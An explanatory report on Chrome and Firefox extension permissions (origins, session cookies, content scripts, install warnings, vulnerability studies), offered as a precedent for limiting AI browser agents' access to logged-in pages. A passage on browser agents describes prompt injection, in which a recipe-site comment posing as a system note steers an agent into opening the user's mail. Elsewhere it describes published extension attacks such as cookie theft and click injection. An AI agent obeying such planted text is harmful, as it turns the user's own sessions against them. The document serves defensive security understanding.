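# Browser extension permissions as a precedent for giving AI agents access to logged-in pages

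## How extensions and AI agents reach logged-in pages

A browser extension is a small program that a user adds to a web browser to change how it works, such as by blocking advertisements, storing passwords or translating pages. These jobs require access to the pages the user visits, often including pages behind a login. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (Seetharam, Nabeel and Melicher, 2025) reports that the Chrome Web Store, Google's catalogue for its Chrome browser, has up to 180,000 extensions and that a typical user installs eight to twelve. Browser makers have worked since 2009 to limit what extensions can do with this access. AI agents that read pages, click and type for a user now run in the same browsers with much the same access, and their developers also have to decide how to limit it.

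### Origins and session cookies

Suppose a user is signed in to a mail site, a bank and a recipe site, each open in its own tab. The recipe site shows comments from strangers and advertisements from unfamiliar companies. None of that material should be able to access the bank balance in another tab.

Browsers isolate tabs from one another by origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011) defines an origin, roughly, as the combination of three parts of a web address, which are the scheme (http or https), the host (such as bank.example) and the port, a number that identifies one service on the host. Whatever follows these doesn't matter, so the bank's statement page and its payment page share an origin. The encrypted https version of the bank's site has a different origin from an unencrypted http version. If they shared one, an attacker on the network could tamper with the unencrypted copy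 and use it to read the encrypted one.

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops code from one origin reading data from another. For example, it stops scripts on a recipe site from reading the user's mail or bank account. The web relies on exceptions to this rule. A page may display images from other origins, run scripts it fetches from them and show their pages in a frame. It may also send requests to them, and Barth points out that blocking all such requests would break ordinary links.

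Sending requests is risky because of cookies. When a user signs in to a bank with a password, the bank's server returns a session cookie, a token that the browser stores and sends back with each later request. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), the standard for cookies, gives the example of a session identifier named SID with the value 31d4d96e407aad42. The server looks up that value, finds the user's session and treats the request as coming from the user. The password is not needed again until the session expires, and Barth considers two weeks a reasonable lifetime for a typical session identifier.

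The browser picks which cookies to attach to a request mainly by where the request is going, and has traditionally given much less weight to who caused it. If the recipe page contains a hidden form addressed to the bank's payment page, the browser may submit it with the bank's cookie attached. The recipe page cannot read the reply, but the payment may have gone through. Security engineers call this cross-site request forgery. Barth traces it to "ambient authority", in which the attacker supplies the address, the browser supplies the authorization, and the server receives both in one request as though the user had sent it. Sites can defend against this by, for example, marking a cookie SameSite=Strict, which tells the browser to withhold it from requests that other sites start.

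### The parts of an extension

The browser deliberately lets extensions past these barriers. An extension's developer lists the permissions it wants in the manifest, a file that also declares the extension's components. A host permission lets the extension read and change pages on named sites, or on all sites. According to *Cross-origin network requests*, a page of Chrome's developer documentation, the permission covers whole hosts because Chrome ignores anything after the host name. A developer therefore cannot use a host permission to request access to the bank's statements but not its payments. According to *Extension Permissions*, from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the browser grants only permissions that are both currently active and listed in the manifest as required or optional.

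An extension's content script runs inside a web page. It works on the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's live representation of everything on the page, including text, buttons and form fields. Chrome's *Content scripts* describes these scripts as running in an "isolated world", which means that their variables stay separate from those of the page. In the documentation's example, the page's own script and the extension each attach a greeting to the same button, one beginning with "hello" and the other with "hola". A click produces both in turn because neither script overwrites the other. The isolation keeps the two sets of code separate, but it does not hide the button, or anything else on the page, from the extension.

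An extension that finds discount codes may have permission to run on every site. When the user opens their bank's site, the browser sends the session cookie, the bank returns a page containing the user's account data, and Chrome injects the extension's content script into that page. The script can read the balance, payees and recent transactions from the DOM. It can also fill in and submit the transfer form, and the browser will attach the session cookie just as it would for the user's own click. Because Chrome treats a content script's requests as coming from the origin of the page it runs in, the script can also fetch other pages of the bank's site without showing them. The same-origin policy, which stops the recipe site from reading the bank's replies, doesn't stop the script from reading them.

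The script never needs the password or the value of the cookie. A bank can block transfers made without the user's knowledge by requiring a new code for each payment, but the script can still read the account information on the page and anything the user types there, including the codes.

Developers can restrict a content script to part of a site, but this gives limited protection. One example in Chrome's documentation runs a script in a newspaper's health section but not in its business section. But a content script confined to the bank's statement page can still request the payment page, since both belong to one origin. Barth explains that browsers do not isolate resources within an origin, so a privilege withheld from one resource is usually obtainable through another.

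The remaining part of an extension is its background code. In current versions of Chrome this is a service worker, a script that runs outside any web page, starts in response to events and stops when idle. It can use more of the browser's functions than a content script can, and the two communicate by passing messages. With a host permission for the bank, background code can request the bank's pages and read the replies even when no bank tab is open. Chrome's *Storage and cookies* adds that the browser treats such requests as same-site, so even SameSite=Strict cookies can go with them. If the extension also has the separate permission for cookies, it can read the bank's cookies directly, as Mozilla's *host permissions* confirms for Firefox. Someone who copies a session cookie out of the browser may be able to continue the session on another machine, and Barth warns that encrypting or signing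 the cookie's contents does not prevent this.

### Malicious, vulnerable and overprivileged extensions

All of this access can be legitimate. A password manager, for example, has to find the login form on a bank's page and type into it. When something goes wrong, the cause may be the developer's intentions, a mistake in the code or the amount of access, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

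A malicious extension does harm on purpose, because whoever controls its code wants the user's data or money. Seetharam and colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks collected 5,551 extensions released between 1 January and 15 September 2025 with AI-related words in their names or descriptions. They found 154 malicious ones that nobody had reported before. That is just under 3 percent of the collection, and the true share may be higher because their methods could have missed some.

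A vulnerable extension comes from an honest developer whose mistake someone else can exploit. In an example from Chrome's documentation, an extension looks up the price of an item on another shop's site. Its content script sends a full web address to the background code, which fetches it and returns the contents. A hostile page may be able to forge the message and substitute its own address. If the extension has access to all sites, the hostile page could supply the address of the bank's account page, and if the request carries the user's cookies, the reply will be the signed-in version. The fix is for the content script to send only an item number and for the background code to build the address itself, so that a forged message can obtain only the price of a different item.

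An overprivileged extension has more access than its function needs. For example, an extension that saves recipes might work on only a few dozen cooking sites but have a host permission for every site on the web. If the developer is honest and the code has no bugs, this may cause no harm for years. But if someone takes over the extension or finds a bug in it, the extra access could let them reach the user's bank account instead of only the user's recipes. The principle of least privilege, that a program should have only the access its task needs, is meant to prevent this.

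Excess access can weaken a browser's defences even when an extension's code is sound and its developer has followed the rules. Content scripts in Chrome used to be able to fetch data from every site in their extension's permissions, whatever page they were running in. Chromium's *Changes to Cross-Origin Requests in Chrome Extension Content Scripts* explains that a content script shares an operating-system process with the web page, so an attacker who exploited a browser bug in that process could issue requests as though the content script had made them. For many extensions, that meant requests to any site. Chrome began removing this ability in early 2019 and scheduled the last exceptions to end in late 2020.

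Seetharam and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the news site Dark Reading on an analysis of more than 300,000 extensions, in which 51 percent requested overly permissive access. The figure is second-hand and depends on what the analysts counted as overly permissive, so it is better evidence that overprivilege is widespread than of its exact extent.

Permissions deal with the three problems unevenly. Narrower permissions cure overprivilege by definition, and they reduce what an attacker can gain from a vulnerable extension. They do much less against malice, because a malicious developer can choose a cover story that justifies the access. For example, the developer of a fake translation extension can request access to every page because a real translator needs it. Chrome's *Declare permissions* tells developers that permissions "help to limit damage if your extension is compromised by malware",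 which assumes the developer is honest. An honest, overprivileged extension can also become malicious, with all its access intact, if someone with bad intentions gets control of it.

### Browser agents

A browser agent is an AI system that reads pages and clicks, types and navigates in a browser for a user. In *Mind the Web*, Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop. The user states a task, such as finding a hotel in Paris for next weekend. The agent gathers the current page's content from the DOM, a screenshot or both, and sends it with the task to a large language model. The model returns an instruction, such as clicking the button labeled "Continue". The agent carries out the instruction, then repeats the process with the new page content until the task is finished.

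How much of the user's life such an agent can reach depends heavily on where it runs. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three settings:

- **An extension in the user's own browser.** The agent works in the browser where the user is already signed in, and it inherits those sessions. In the running example it can open the mail site and the bank at once. Other standing grants come along too: if the user once allowed a video-meeting site to use the camera, the agent can join a meeting there with the camera on. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome belongs to this group.
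- **A clean local browser.** The agent starts a fresh browser on the user's machine, with no cookies or saved passwords from the everyday one. It inherits no sessions, though the user can sign in by hand or supply credentials as part of the task. It does have access to files on the machine.
- **A remote browser.** The agent runs on a computer elsewhere and starts with neither the user's sessions nor the user's files. Some products soften this. OpenAI's Operator, an agent of 2025, let users enter credentials during a session and could keep them for later ones.

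An agent built into a browser by its maker, such as Google's Gemini in Chrome, doesn't fit any of these descriptions exactly. Like an extension, though, it works in the user's logged-in sessions.

Access to a user's logged-in sessions makes these agents useful, but it also makes prompt injection dangerous. In a prompt injection, someone places text in content an AI system reads to make it follow their instructions instead of its user's. On a recipe site, this could be a comment disguised as a system note that tells the agent a more complete answer is available at another address. The attacker only needs to be able to post a comment, without exploiting a browser bug or running a script on the page.

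Security engineers have long called this kind of program a confused deputy, meaning a program with legitimate access that another party induces to use that access on its behalf. The browser is a confused deputy when it submits the recipe site's forged payment with the bank's cookie attached. The price-lookup extension is one when it fetches the bank's page for a hostile site, and an agent is one when it opens the user's mail because a stranger told it to in a comment.

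The developer of the price-lookup extension could fix the vulnerability by rewriting one message handler. An agent's developer has no equivalent line of code to fix, because the agent's job is to read whatever is on the page and decide what to do next. Limits on the agent's access therefore matter more. Extension permissions are the longest-running attempt to set such limits for programs that work inside a signed-in browser, but they were designed for fixed code whose developer could list in advance the sites it would need. The access an agent needs depends on what the user has just typed.

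## Firefox's fully trusted add-ons and Chrome's 2009 permission system

Early Firefox extensions, which Mozilla called add-ons, didn't have to request particular kinds of access because they all received full access. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010) report in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities* that one in three Firefox users ran at least one extension, and that extensions ran with the user's full privileges. They could start other programs and read and write any file the user could, so an extension that saved recipes could also open the user's tax returns.

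Firefox had only two levels of privilege. *Vetting Browser Extensions For Security Vulnerabilities with VEX*, which presents a tool for finding flaws in extensions, calls them "page" and "chrome". (Here "chrome" is an old word for a browser's own interface, not Google's browser.) Code at the page level could only access content from its own site. Code at the chrome level could access every web page, the browser's internal state, the file system and the network. All extensions ran at the chrome level, however little they did. They also weren't isolated from one another. Sears (2009), in *The Dangers of Firefox Extensions*, summarises a conference talk in which Roberto Suggi Liverani and Nick Freeman warned that one extension could silently modify another.

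Because Firefox fully trusted its add-ons, a developer's small mistake could have serious consequences. Mozilla's documentation gave the example of an extension that displays RSS feeds, the lists of new articles that many sites publish. The extension takes the HTML of a feed, formats it and inserts it into its own window. If someone has put a script in the feed, the script runs with the extension's privileges, and whoever wrote the script can read the user's cookies, browsing history and files. Djeric and Goel, in *Securing Script-Based Extensibility in Web Browsers*, trace this kind of attack to the combination of powerful browser functions and untrusted page content in one program.

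Mozilla's main safeguard was review by volunteers, who vetted each new extension and each revision before it appeared in the official catalogue. They tried it out in a virtual machine and used a tool that searched the code for signs of common bugs. This was a lot of work for volunteers. The ad blocker Adblock Plus had over 11,000 lines of code. NoScript, which controls the scripts that pages may run, had over 19,000 and went through 48 releases between January and early October 2011. When the VEX researchers ran their automated tool on 2,460 extensions, it led them to seven previously unknown vulnerabilities but found only five of the 18 already known.

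Barth and colleagues examined 25 popular Firefox extensions and found that 22 of them (88 percent) needed less than the full set of privileges. Nineteen (76 percent) used "unnecessarily powerful APIs", meaning interfaces to the browser's functions that were more powerful than the extension's task required. For example, an extension might save a single setting through an interface that can write any file, and a browser that removed that interface would break the extension. Mozilla could not have solved this problem simply by adding a list of permissions to Firefox, since many extensions would still have needed the powerful interfaces to keep working.

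The sample was small, and Barth and colleagues were proposing their own design, which Google adopted as Chrome's extension system.

### Who the design was meant to stop

Barth explained the thinking behind the new system in the Chromium Blog's *Security in Depth* (2009). The team chose different defences against malicious extensions and against "benign-but-buggy" ones.

The team mainly tried to keep users from installing malicious extensions. Most users would get their extensions from Google's gallery, where a bad extension would earn a bad reputation and Google could remove it. Installing one from elsewhere would feel much like running a downloaded program. Barth argued that this added no new danger, since an attacker who could trick someone into installing an extension could also trick them into running a program. He did not claim that the browser could recognise a malicious extension by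 its behaviour. Some honest extensions record passwords and send them to a server, just as a malicious one might.

The technical mechanisms were designed for buggy extensions, whose developers are rarely security experts. Chrome also showed users each extension's permissions at installation, but the permissions restricted a compromised extension whether or not anyone had read them.

### The three mechanisms

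The first mechanism, privilege separation, came out of experience with Greasemonkey, a Firefox extension that lets people run their own scripts on web pages. Greasemonkey gave those scripts powerful functions, including one that fetched data from any site. Boodman (2009) recounts in a design note on content scripts that bugs sometimes leaked these functions to the web pages. Chrome's developers therefore divided each extension into a content script, which had no special functions, and a core, which held the extension's permissions and was the forerunner of today's service worker. The two run in separate operating-system processes and can communicate only by exchanging messages.

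In a recipe-saving extension, for example, the content script would read the ingredients from the page and send them to the core, which would store them. A hostile recipe page that took control of the content script would gain little, because it already controls its own page. To reach the user's other sites, it would have to send a message that made the core do something harmful, so Boodman warned developers to check messages carefully. He modelled the arrangement on Chrome, in which the processes that display web pages must ask a more privileged process to do anything important.

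The second mechanism, the isolated world, came a little later. JavaScript code handles each element of a page through an object called a wrapper. In the design of April 2009, the page's script and the content script shared one table of wrappers. If the page attached a function to an element, a content script that used the same element could also reach the function, so the two programs could reach each other's code. Boodman suggested giving each program its own table, so that one button on the page would have a separate wrapper in each "world". Barth submitted code to support this two months later, in *Teach V8 bindings about isolated worlds* (2009). Boodman (2010) writes in *Academic paper on Chromium extensions* that, as a result, programs that share a page cannot exchange references to JavaScript objects.

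Permissions were the third mechanism. An attacker who takes over the core gets only the access that the manifest lists. Barth's example was Gmail Checker, an extension that requested access only to Gmail, so someone who compromised it would not gain access to the user's bank.

To attack an extension, a web page would thus have to break out of its own JavaScript world into the content script's, then get a harmful message past the extension's core. Even then, it would have only the extension's permissions.

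### A malicious extension with ordinary permissions

None of this does much to stop a malicious developer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012) demonstrated this in *Chrome Extensions* by building an extension called Bang!, which sent spam, flooded a server with requests and stole passwords. It didn't need a browser bug, and it received its instructions through Chrome's normal update system, which checked for new versions every few hours.

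To steal a password, Bang! requested access to browser tabs and to a single site, Citibank's online banking. Its content script read the user name and password as the user typed them. It could easily send the password out of the browser without permission for any other site, because a content script can add a frame or an image whose address is on the attacker's server and contains the password. The browser sends that address to the server when it loads the frame or image. The same-origin policy permits this, and the attacker doesn't need to read the reply.

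Liu and colleagues objected that one host permission covered too many things. A translation extension has to read every page the user visits, but it only needs to exchange data with its own translation server. Chrome could not let an extension read every site without also letting it contact every site. They built a modified version of Chrome that separated the two permissions, stopped content scripts from adding new destinations to a page without permission, and hid password fields from scripts without special clearance. These changes would have stopped a fake translator from sending passwords to an unrelated server. The researchers conceded that the changes would not help if the attacker owned the translation server, though a user would then have only one server to judge.

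### A review of 100 extensions

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture*, Carlini, Felt and Wagner (2012) tested the system against the problem it was designed for, outsiders exploiting flaws in extensions. They examined the 50 most popular extensions in Chrome's official directory in June 2011 and 50 more chosen at random. They excluded malicious extensions, which they said call for completely different tactics.

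They considered two kinds of attacker. A web attacker controls some of the content on a page the user visits, such as an advertisement or a comment. A network attacker shares an insecure network with the user, such as café Wi-Fi, and can read and alter anything sent over unencrypted HTTP.

The researchers reviewed each extension in three steps. They first used the extension while watching its network traffic, and fed it malicious data. They then read its source code and traced whether data from untrusted sources could reach a point where the browser would run it as code. Finally, they matched the code to the behaviour they had seen, looking for anything they had missed. They confirmed every vulnerability by building a working attack. They also tried a commercial code-analysis tool on six of the extensions, and it found nothing beyond what they had already found by hand.

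They found 70 vulnerabilities in 40 of the 100 extensions. In 27 extensions, a flaw in the core could give an attacker full control of the extension. Popular extensions were no safer than randomly chosen ones. Of the vulnerable extensions, 22 were from the popular group and 18 from the random group, and the most popular had 768,154 users. Many of the mistakes were basic. In 31 extensions, at least one flaw arose because the developer had used HTTP when the encrypted HTTPS was available, or had inserted plain text into a page in a way that let the browser run scripts hidden in it.

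The researchers reached the developers of 32 vulnerable extensions. Nineteen fixed the problems, and seven more acknowledged them but had not fully fixed them by February 2012. Google had published two of the extensions that remained unpatched. Several developers had introduced new vulnerabilities in the meantime.

Isolated worlds protected content scripts very well. Only three extensions had a vulnerable content script, and an attacker could run code of their choosing in only two of those. Developers had been no more careful with content scripts than with the rest of their code. Six extensions had content scripts that inserted untrusted data into a page as HTML, the same mistake as in Mozilla's RSS example. But when a content script does this in Chrome, any script in the data runs in the page's world instead of the extension's, so it may harm the website but not the content script. The core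 has no such protection, and the same mistake accounted for 20 of the 50 vulnerabilities there.

Few attacks got through to the content script, so privilege separation rarely had a chance to help. To find out how well it would have worked, the researchers looked at 61 extensions with sound content scripts and asked what an attacker could do after taking one over. In 38 of them, the attacker would have gained none of the core's permissions. In the other 23, the way the developer had set up the messages would have given the attacker some of those permissions (19 extensions) or all of them (four). AdBlock's content script, for example, could send the core the name of a function to run. The developer intended only a fixed set of functions, but the core would accept the name of any function available to it, including the one that runs arbitrary text as code.

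Most attacks on the core bypassed content scripts. Of the 50 core vulnerabilities, 44 came from scripts or data that the core itself had fetched over unencrypted HTTP. Google Dictionary fetched definitions this way and inserted them into one of its own pages, so a stranger on the same Wi-Fi network could replace a definition with a script. Another five came from what Carlini and colleagues call website metadata, such as page titles. An extension named Speeddial copied the titles of recently closed tabs into a page of its core. A site could put a script in its title and gain all of Speeddial's permissions once the user closed the tab.

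Carlini and colleagues concluded that isolated worlds made privilege separation largely unnecessary. Boodman had made a similar prediction in 2009, that content scripts could safely fetch data from other sites once they ran in isolated worlds. Chrome allowed this by 2012 but began withdrawing the ability in 2019 to guard against attackers who exploit browser bugs. The 2012 review evaluated privilege separation as a defense against extension developers' mistakes and did not consider browser bugs. Keeping important privileges in a separate process proved worthwhile against those bugs.

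### What permissions saved

Permissions matter once an attacker controls an extension's core, which was possible in 27 of the extensions. Carlini and colleagues sorted these 27 by the worst thing an attacker could do with each. The percentages are theirs, and the counts are calculated from them.

| Severity | What the attacker gains | Share | Extensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Access to pages on all websites | 44% | 12 |
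| Medium | Private data such as browsing history, or access to particular sites with financial or important personal data | 30% | 8 |
| Low | Access to particular sites without sensitive data, or the power to cause a nuisance, such as filling up storage | 11% | 3 |
| None | No permissions | 15% | 4 |

The category above these is "critical", which means an attacker can run any program on the user's computer. The researchers reason that all 27 extensions would have been critical without a permission system, as flawed Firefox add-ons were. By that reasoning, permissions reduced the harm in all 27 cases, and in 15 of them also kept the attacker from reading every site.

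This comparison somewhat overstates the effect of declared permissions. A Chrome extension could reach the critical level only by including a binary plugin, which is ordinary software outside the extension system's protections. About 1.4 percent of extensions had one, and the researchers excluded them from the sample. The other extensions could not run programs on the user's computer, whatever their developers wrote in the manifest. The drop from critical to high therefore came from the platform's general limits, and only the further drop to medium, low or none depended on which permissions each developer chose.

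The 12 extensions at the top of the table are the most worrying for logged-in pages. An attacker who took over one of them could read the user's bank account, mail and any other site where the user was signed in, though not the user's files. The declared permissions gave those accounts no protection because they already included every site. The medium group is harder to judge because it includes extensions that would have revealed only which pages the user had visited, but also any with access to all of Google's sites, which might include the user's mail. In the seven remaining cases, permissions limited the damage, as Barth had hoped they would with Gmail Checker. For example, an attacker who compromised an extension for cricket scores would have gained access only to a cricket site.

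Each of the 27 extensions accounts for almost four percentage points, so the exact split is only a rough guide. Permissions probably also protected users of the most popular extensions less well. Liu and colleagues listed the permissions of the 30 most popular extensions in May 2011, and 19 had access to all sites. A flaw in the core of any of those 19 would have been in the high group.

Carlini and colleagues had expected careless developers to request more permissions than they needed. But the 27 extensions with core vulnerabilities requested permissions at a slightly lower rate than the other 73, although the difference was not statistically significant. This is encouraging for permission systems because it suggests that a developer who cannot write secure code may still be able to write a reasonable list of permissions.

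### Click injection

None of the three mechanisms would have stopped one of the flaws in the review. Extensions often add buttons and links to web pages and wait for the user to click them. But a script on the page can also generate clicks, and at the time of the study extensions could not tell these from the user's own. A script on a hostile page could therefore click an extension's button and trigger the extension's action. Carlini and colleagues call this click injection.

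Their example was Google Voice, an extension that turned phone numbers on web pages into links. When the user clicked a number, the extension displayed a box asking them to confirm the call. The extension drew this box inside the web page, so a hostile page could generate a click on the link and then another on the confirmation button. The extension would then place a call from the user's account without the user doing anything.

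The extension had become the page's confused deputy, and Chrome's defenses didn't prevent it. Isolated worlds didn't help because the page never touched the extension's variables. It used the shared DOM, which the extension also needed to put its link on the page. Privilege separation didn't help because the content script was sending the core a message it was supposed to send. Permissions didn't help because the extension's purpose was to place calls.

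Mozilla describes a related trick in its guidance on a later kind of Firefox add-on. Browsers have a standard function that shows a confirmation box and returns "true" if the user agrees. A hostile page could replace it with one that returned "true" without showing anything, and an add-on that relied on it would proceed as if the user had agreed. Mozilla addressed this by giving add-ons access to the original function even when the page had replaced it. That fix would not have protected Google Voice, because the page there pressed the button without replacing anything. A confirmation box has to be somewhere the page cannot reach, such as the browser's own interface.

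Carlini and colleagues found only this one case of click injection. Seventeen of the 100 extensions responded to clicks or similar events on web pages, but most of them just turned part of their display on or off. The danger depends on what a click can do, and few extensions in 2011 did anything as consequential as placing a phone call.

### A second line of defence

The researchers concluded that a new platform should have permissions as a second line of defence, but that they are "not effective enough to be relied on as the only defense mechanism". In 12 of the 27 extensions, permissions had left every website open to the attacker, so it was better to prevent the flaws in the first place.

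Carlini and colleagues thought that many of the vulnerabilities could be prevented fairly easily. If Chrome stopped extensions from loading scripts over unencrypted HTTP and from running scripts embedded in their HTML, 47 of the 50 core vulnerabilities would disappear. The second ban would break 79 of the 100 extensions, but their developers could repair all of them without major changes. The researchers wanted both bans to be compulsory because many developers had ignored simple, optional precautions.

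Partly because of this study, Google made a similar policy mandatory from Chrome 18 for extensions that used the browser's new features. Google also banned the functions that turn text into code, which went slightly further than the researchers had advised. The researchers estimated that the policy would remove every core vulnerability they had found and permanently break two of the 100 extensions. Developers could still load scripts from servers they trusted over an encrypted connection, until Google banned remote code years later in Manifest V3, the current version of its extension platform.

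By 2012 Safari had adopted an extension platform identical to Chrome's, and Mozilla offered a new kit for building Firefox add-ons out of modules with separate privileges. Mozilla later replaced its fully trusted add-ons with WebExtensions, which, according to *Security Analysis of Firefox WebExtensions* (Bhavaraju, Smith and Zhang, 2018), was designed to be compatible across browsers and to address several problems of the old model.

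## The install warning about all your data on all websites

When a user adds an extension to Chrome, the browser reads the manifest and shows a box listing some of what the extension will be able to do. The user can accept the whole list or cancel. If the extension has access to every site, the list includes the line "Read and change all your data on all websites".

### From manifest to warning

The recipe-saving extension from earlier might have this manifest:

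```json
{
  "name": "Recipe Saver",
  "version": "1.0",
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "permissions": ["storage", "cookies", "tabs", "notifications"],
  "host_permissions": ["<all_urls>"]
}
```

The extension requests five permissions, but the user sees two warnings. The host permission `<all_urls>` produces the warning about all websites, and `notifications` produces "Display notifications". The `tabs` permission would produce "Read your browsing history" on its own, but Chrome omits that warning because an extension that can read every page can already tell which pages the user visits. The other two, `storage` and `cookies`, produce no warning.

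Google's *Permissions* lists nearly 80 permissions, and more than half of them have no warning. Chromium considers some of these, such as `storage`, relatively harmless. The `cookies` permission is not harmless and also has no warning, but an extension can only read the cookies of sites for which it has a host permission, which does have a warning.

Chrome would show the same warning for an all-sites extension with or without the `cookies` permission, so the user can't tell from the warning whether the extension can copy session cookies. In *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions*, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) built an extension that let users view and edit their cookies while it secretly sent copies to another server. They used it to take the cookies of test accounts at Google, Amazon and Facebook, loaded them into a fresh copy of Firefox and got into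 the accounts without a password.

Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues (2022) point out that Chrome warns users when an extension can display notifications, but not when it has the two permissions for watching and blocking network traffic.

Chromium's developers merge warnings because they want to show as few as possible while keeping them accurate. If an extension requests access to all of Google's sites and also to Google Maps, the user sees only the warning for the broader request. Google's *Declare permissions and warn users* lists four ways to request all sites, including one that covers only unencrypted pages and one that covers only encrypted pages. All four produce the same warning. (In that older version, the warning ended "on the websites you visit".) A request for one site produces a warning with that site's name.

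Chrome also shows the same warning whether an extension requests host permission for every site or only requests to run content scripts there, although content scripts alone give it fewer powers. Five other permissions trigger the same warning without any host permission. They include `proxy`, which lets an extension choose the server that the user's traffic passes through, and `debugger`, which gives an extension access to the tools developers use to inspect and control pages. `debugger` also adds a second warning about the "page debugger backend".

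### When an update needs consent

Chrome updates extensions in the background. If a new version would produce a warning that the user hasn't accepted, Chrome disables the extension until the user agrees. Otherwise the update installs silently.

Chromium's documentation explains that the browser compares warnings, not permissions. If the next version of Recipe Saver added `bookmarks`, Chrome would disable the extension because the user has never accepted "Read and change your bookmarks". If it added `webRequest`, which lets it observe network traffic, the update would install without a prompt. The developer could also rewrite the code to collect bank balances instead of recipes without requesting a new permission. Attackers have used updates like this to exploit extensions that users already trusted.

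Chrome also remembers what each user has granted. Suppose version 1 of an extension requests bookmarks, version 2 drops the request and version 3 brings it back. Someone who installed version 1 gets version 3 without a prompt, but someone who started with version 2 has to approve the permission. A new optional permission never disables an extension, because the user decides on it later.

Even a small change can trigger the rule. In *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update* (2025), a developer named Mujtaba Idrees complained on Chromium's extensions forum that a small bug fix had disabled his extension even though it requested no new sites. Oliver Dunk, who works on Chrome extensions at Google, replied that the release had added `http://localhost:3000`, an address on the user's own computer of the kind developers use for testing. Chrome treated it as a new host and asked for consent.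 By contrast, an extension that already had access to all sites could have added access to every site's cookies without a prompt.

Developers worry about these prompts because some users never respond to them. In *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* (2016), Wladimir Palant, the developer of Adblock Plus, describes writing an extension that fixed the links in Google's search results and later finding that it could do the same for other search engines. But requesting access to those sites would have disabled the extension for everyone who had it, and in his experience a significant percentage of users never turn an extension back on. The consent rule, which is meant to stop extensions from gaining access unnoticed, therefore also gives developers a reason to request access to all sites in version 1, even if they don't need it yet.

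The security company LayerX reports in its *Browser Extension Security Report 2026* that 34 percent of extensions increased their permissions over twelve months. Some of those increases would have needed the user's consent, and others would have fallen under warnings the user had already accepted.

### How many extensions have broad access

Estimates of how many extensions can reach every site range from about one in nine to nearly all, mainly because researchers have counted different sets of extensions.

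*The Effectiveness of Application Permissions* (Felt, Greenwood and Wagner, 2011) was an early study of Chrome extensions. According to the slides for *Is this App Safe?* (2018), it found that popular extensions requested more permissions. The slides report the same tendency across Facebook, Android and Chrome, and suggest that popular programs may request more permissions because they do more.

Heule, Rifkin and colleagues (2015) measured this for the all-sites warning in *The Most Dangerous Code in the Browser*, using the manifests of the 500 most popular Chrome extensions, which they downloaded on 20 April 2015. The least popular of these had more than 76,000 users. Kariryaa, Savino and colleagues (2021) checked the most downloaded Firefox extensions while preparing *Understanding Users' Knowledge about the Privacy and Security of Browser Extensions*. Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes collected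 extensions from the entire Chrome and Firefox stores.

Two security companies have published newer figures. Extension Auditor's *We Scanned 534,000 Chrome Extensions* (undated) covers the Chrome store. LayerX's *Enterprise Browser Extension Security Report 2026* covers extensions installed in companies. It draws on data from more than one million devices, according to Security Boulevard's *Over Permissive and Proliferating* (2026).

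| Source | Extensions counted | What counted as broad access | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heule and colleagues | 500 most popular for Chrome, 2015 | Produces the all-sites warning | Over 71% |
| Heule and colleagues | 50 most popular for Chrome, 2015 | Produces the all-sites warning | 88% |
| Kariryaa and colleagues | 50 most downloaded for Firefox, published 2021 | Requests data on all websites | 94% (47 of 50) |
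| Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes | 119,152 in the Chrome store, published 2024 | Host permissions include `<all_urls>` | 34% (calculated from their counts) |
| Extension Auditor | 226,550 active in the Chrome store, undated | Requests access to all URLs | 11.3% |
| LayerX | Installed in companies, 2026 | "High" or "critical" on LayerX's own scale | About 75% |

The two figures for the Chrome store are hard to reconcile. Extension Auditor doesn't explain its method, and may have left out extensions whose access to every site comes only from content scripts. It also counts 294,050 active extensions, far more than the 180,000 that Seetharam and colleagues gave for the store in 2025. The academic figure is more trustworthy but older.

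Popular extensions request broad access much more often than extensions in the store as a whole. Someone with eight extensions from the top 500 has probably accepted the all-sites warning five or six times, if the 2015 rate still holds.

A high rate of broad access doesn't prove that developers ask for too much. Heule and colleagues did not investigate how many of the extensions needed the access they requested. Picazo-Sanchez and colleagues examined need in *Are Chrome Extensions Compliant with the Spirit of Least Privilege?* and found that only 39.8 percent of the extensions they analysed complied with that principle. That figure covers permissions in general, so the share with unnecessary access to all sites could be quite different.

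### What users understand

Kariryaa and colleagues ran an online survey of 353 people who used browser extensions. The participants were young (28 on average) and well educated, and a high proportion had a background in computer science, so the general public probably knows less than they did.

The researchers asked participants whether an ad blocker can read the passwords a user enters on websites. It can, if it has access to all sites. Forty percent of the participants said it could not, 51 percent didn't know, and only 9 percent said yes, although the researchers' count of 41 people would be closer to 12 percent. About 85 percent of the participants used an ad blocker.

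The researchers also asked participants whether an extension could do each of ten things. All ten were possible, though some would need help from a program outside the browser. Of the participants, 84 percent knew that an extension could block a web page, which is close to what ad blockers do, and 54 percent thought one could read user names and passwords and store them on an outside server. Fewer than a third thought one could change the password of a social media account, although the same permission allows it. People seemed to know what their own extensions were for, but not that the same access could serve other purposes.

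When shown Chrome's permission box, participants were split: 35 percent recalled having seen it or something similar, 28 percent said they had not, and the rest weren't sure. Of those who remembered one, 68 percent said it had influenced their decision about an extension. People may overstate how carefully they make such decisions, so this is weak evidence that the warnings change behaviour.

To test whether reading the warning helps, the researchers built a dummy extension with all the permissions of five popular ones, including Adblock Plus and Grammarly, and captured the warning boxes that Chrome, Firefox and Safari displayed for it. Each participant saw one of the three boxes at random and then judged the ten scenarios again. The researchers scored the five scenarios that the permissions alone allowed, adding a point for each right answer and subtracting one for each wrong one. The median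 score rose from two to three out of five. Even after seeing a box, 30 percent of participants scored zero or less.

Chrome's and Firefox's general statements improved scores slightly, but Safari's box, which specifically mentioned passwords, phone numbers and credit cards, did not improve them overall. It worked about as well as the others for the scenario about reading passwords, but participants who saw it were less likely to recognise the other four scenarios. Kariryaa and colleagues concluded that the examples had narrowed people's idea of what the permission covered.

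Even the modest improvement may overstate how much people learned. All five scored scenarios described things an extension could do, so participants who became more suspicious of extensions would have gained points without understanding them better. The study had no control group that answered twice without seeing a box, so it is unclear how much of the change came from being asked again.

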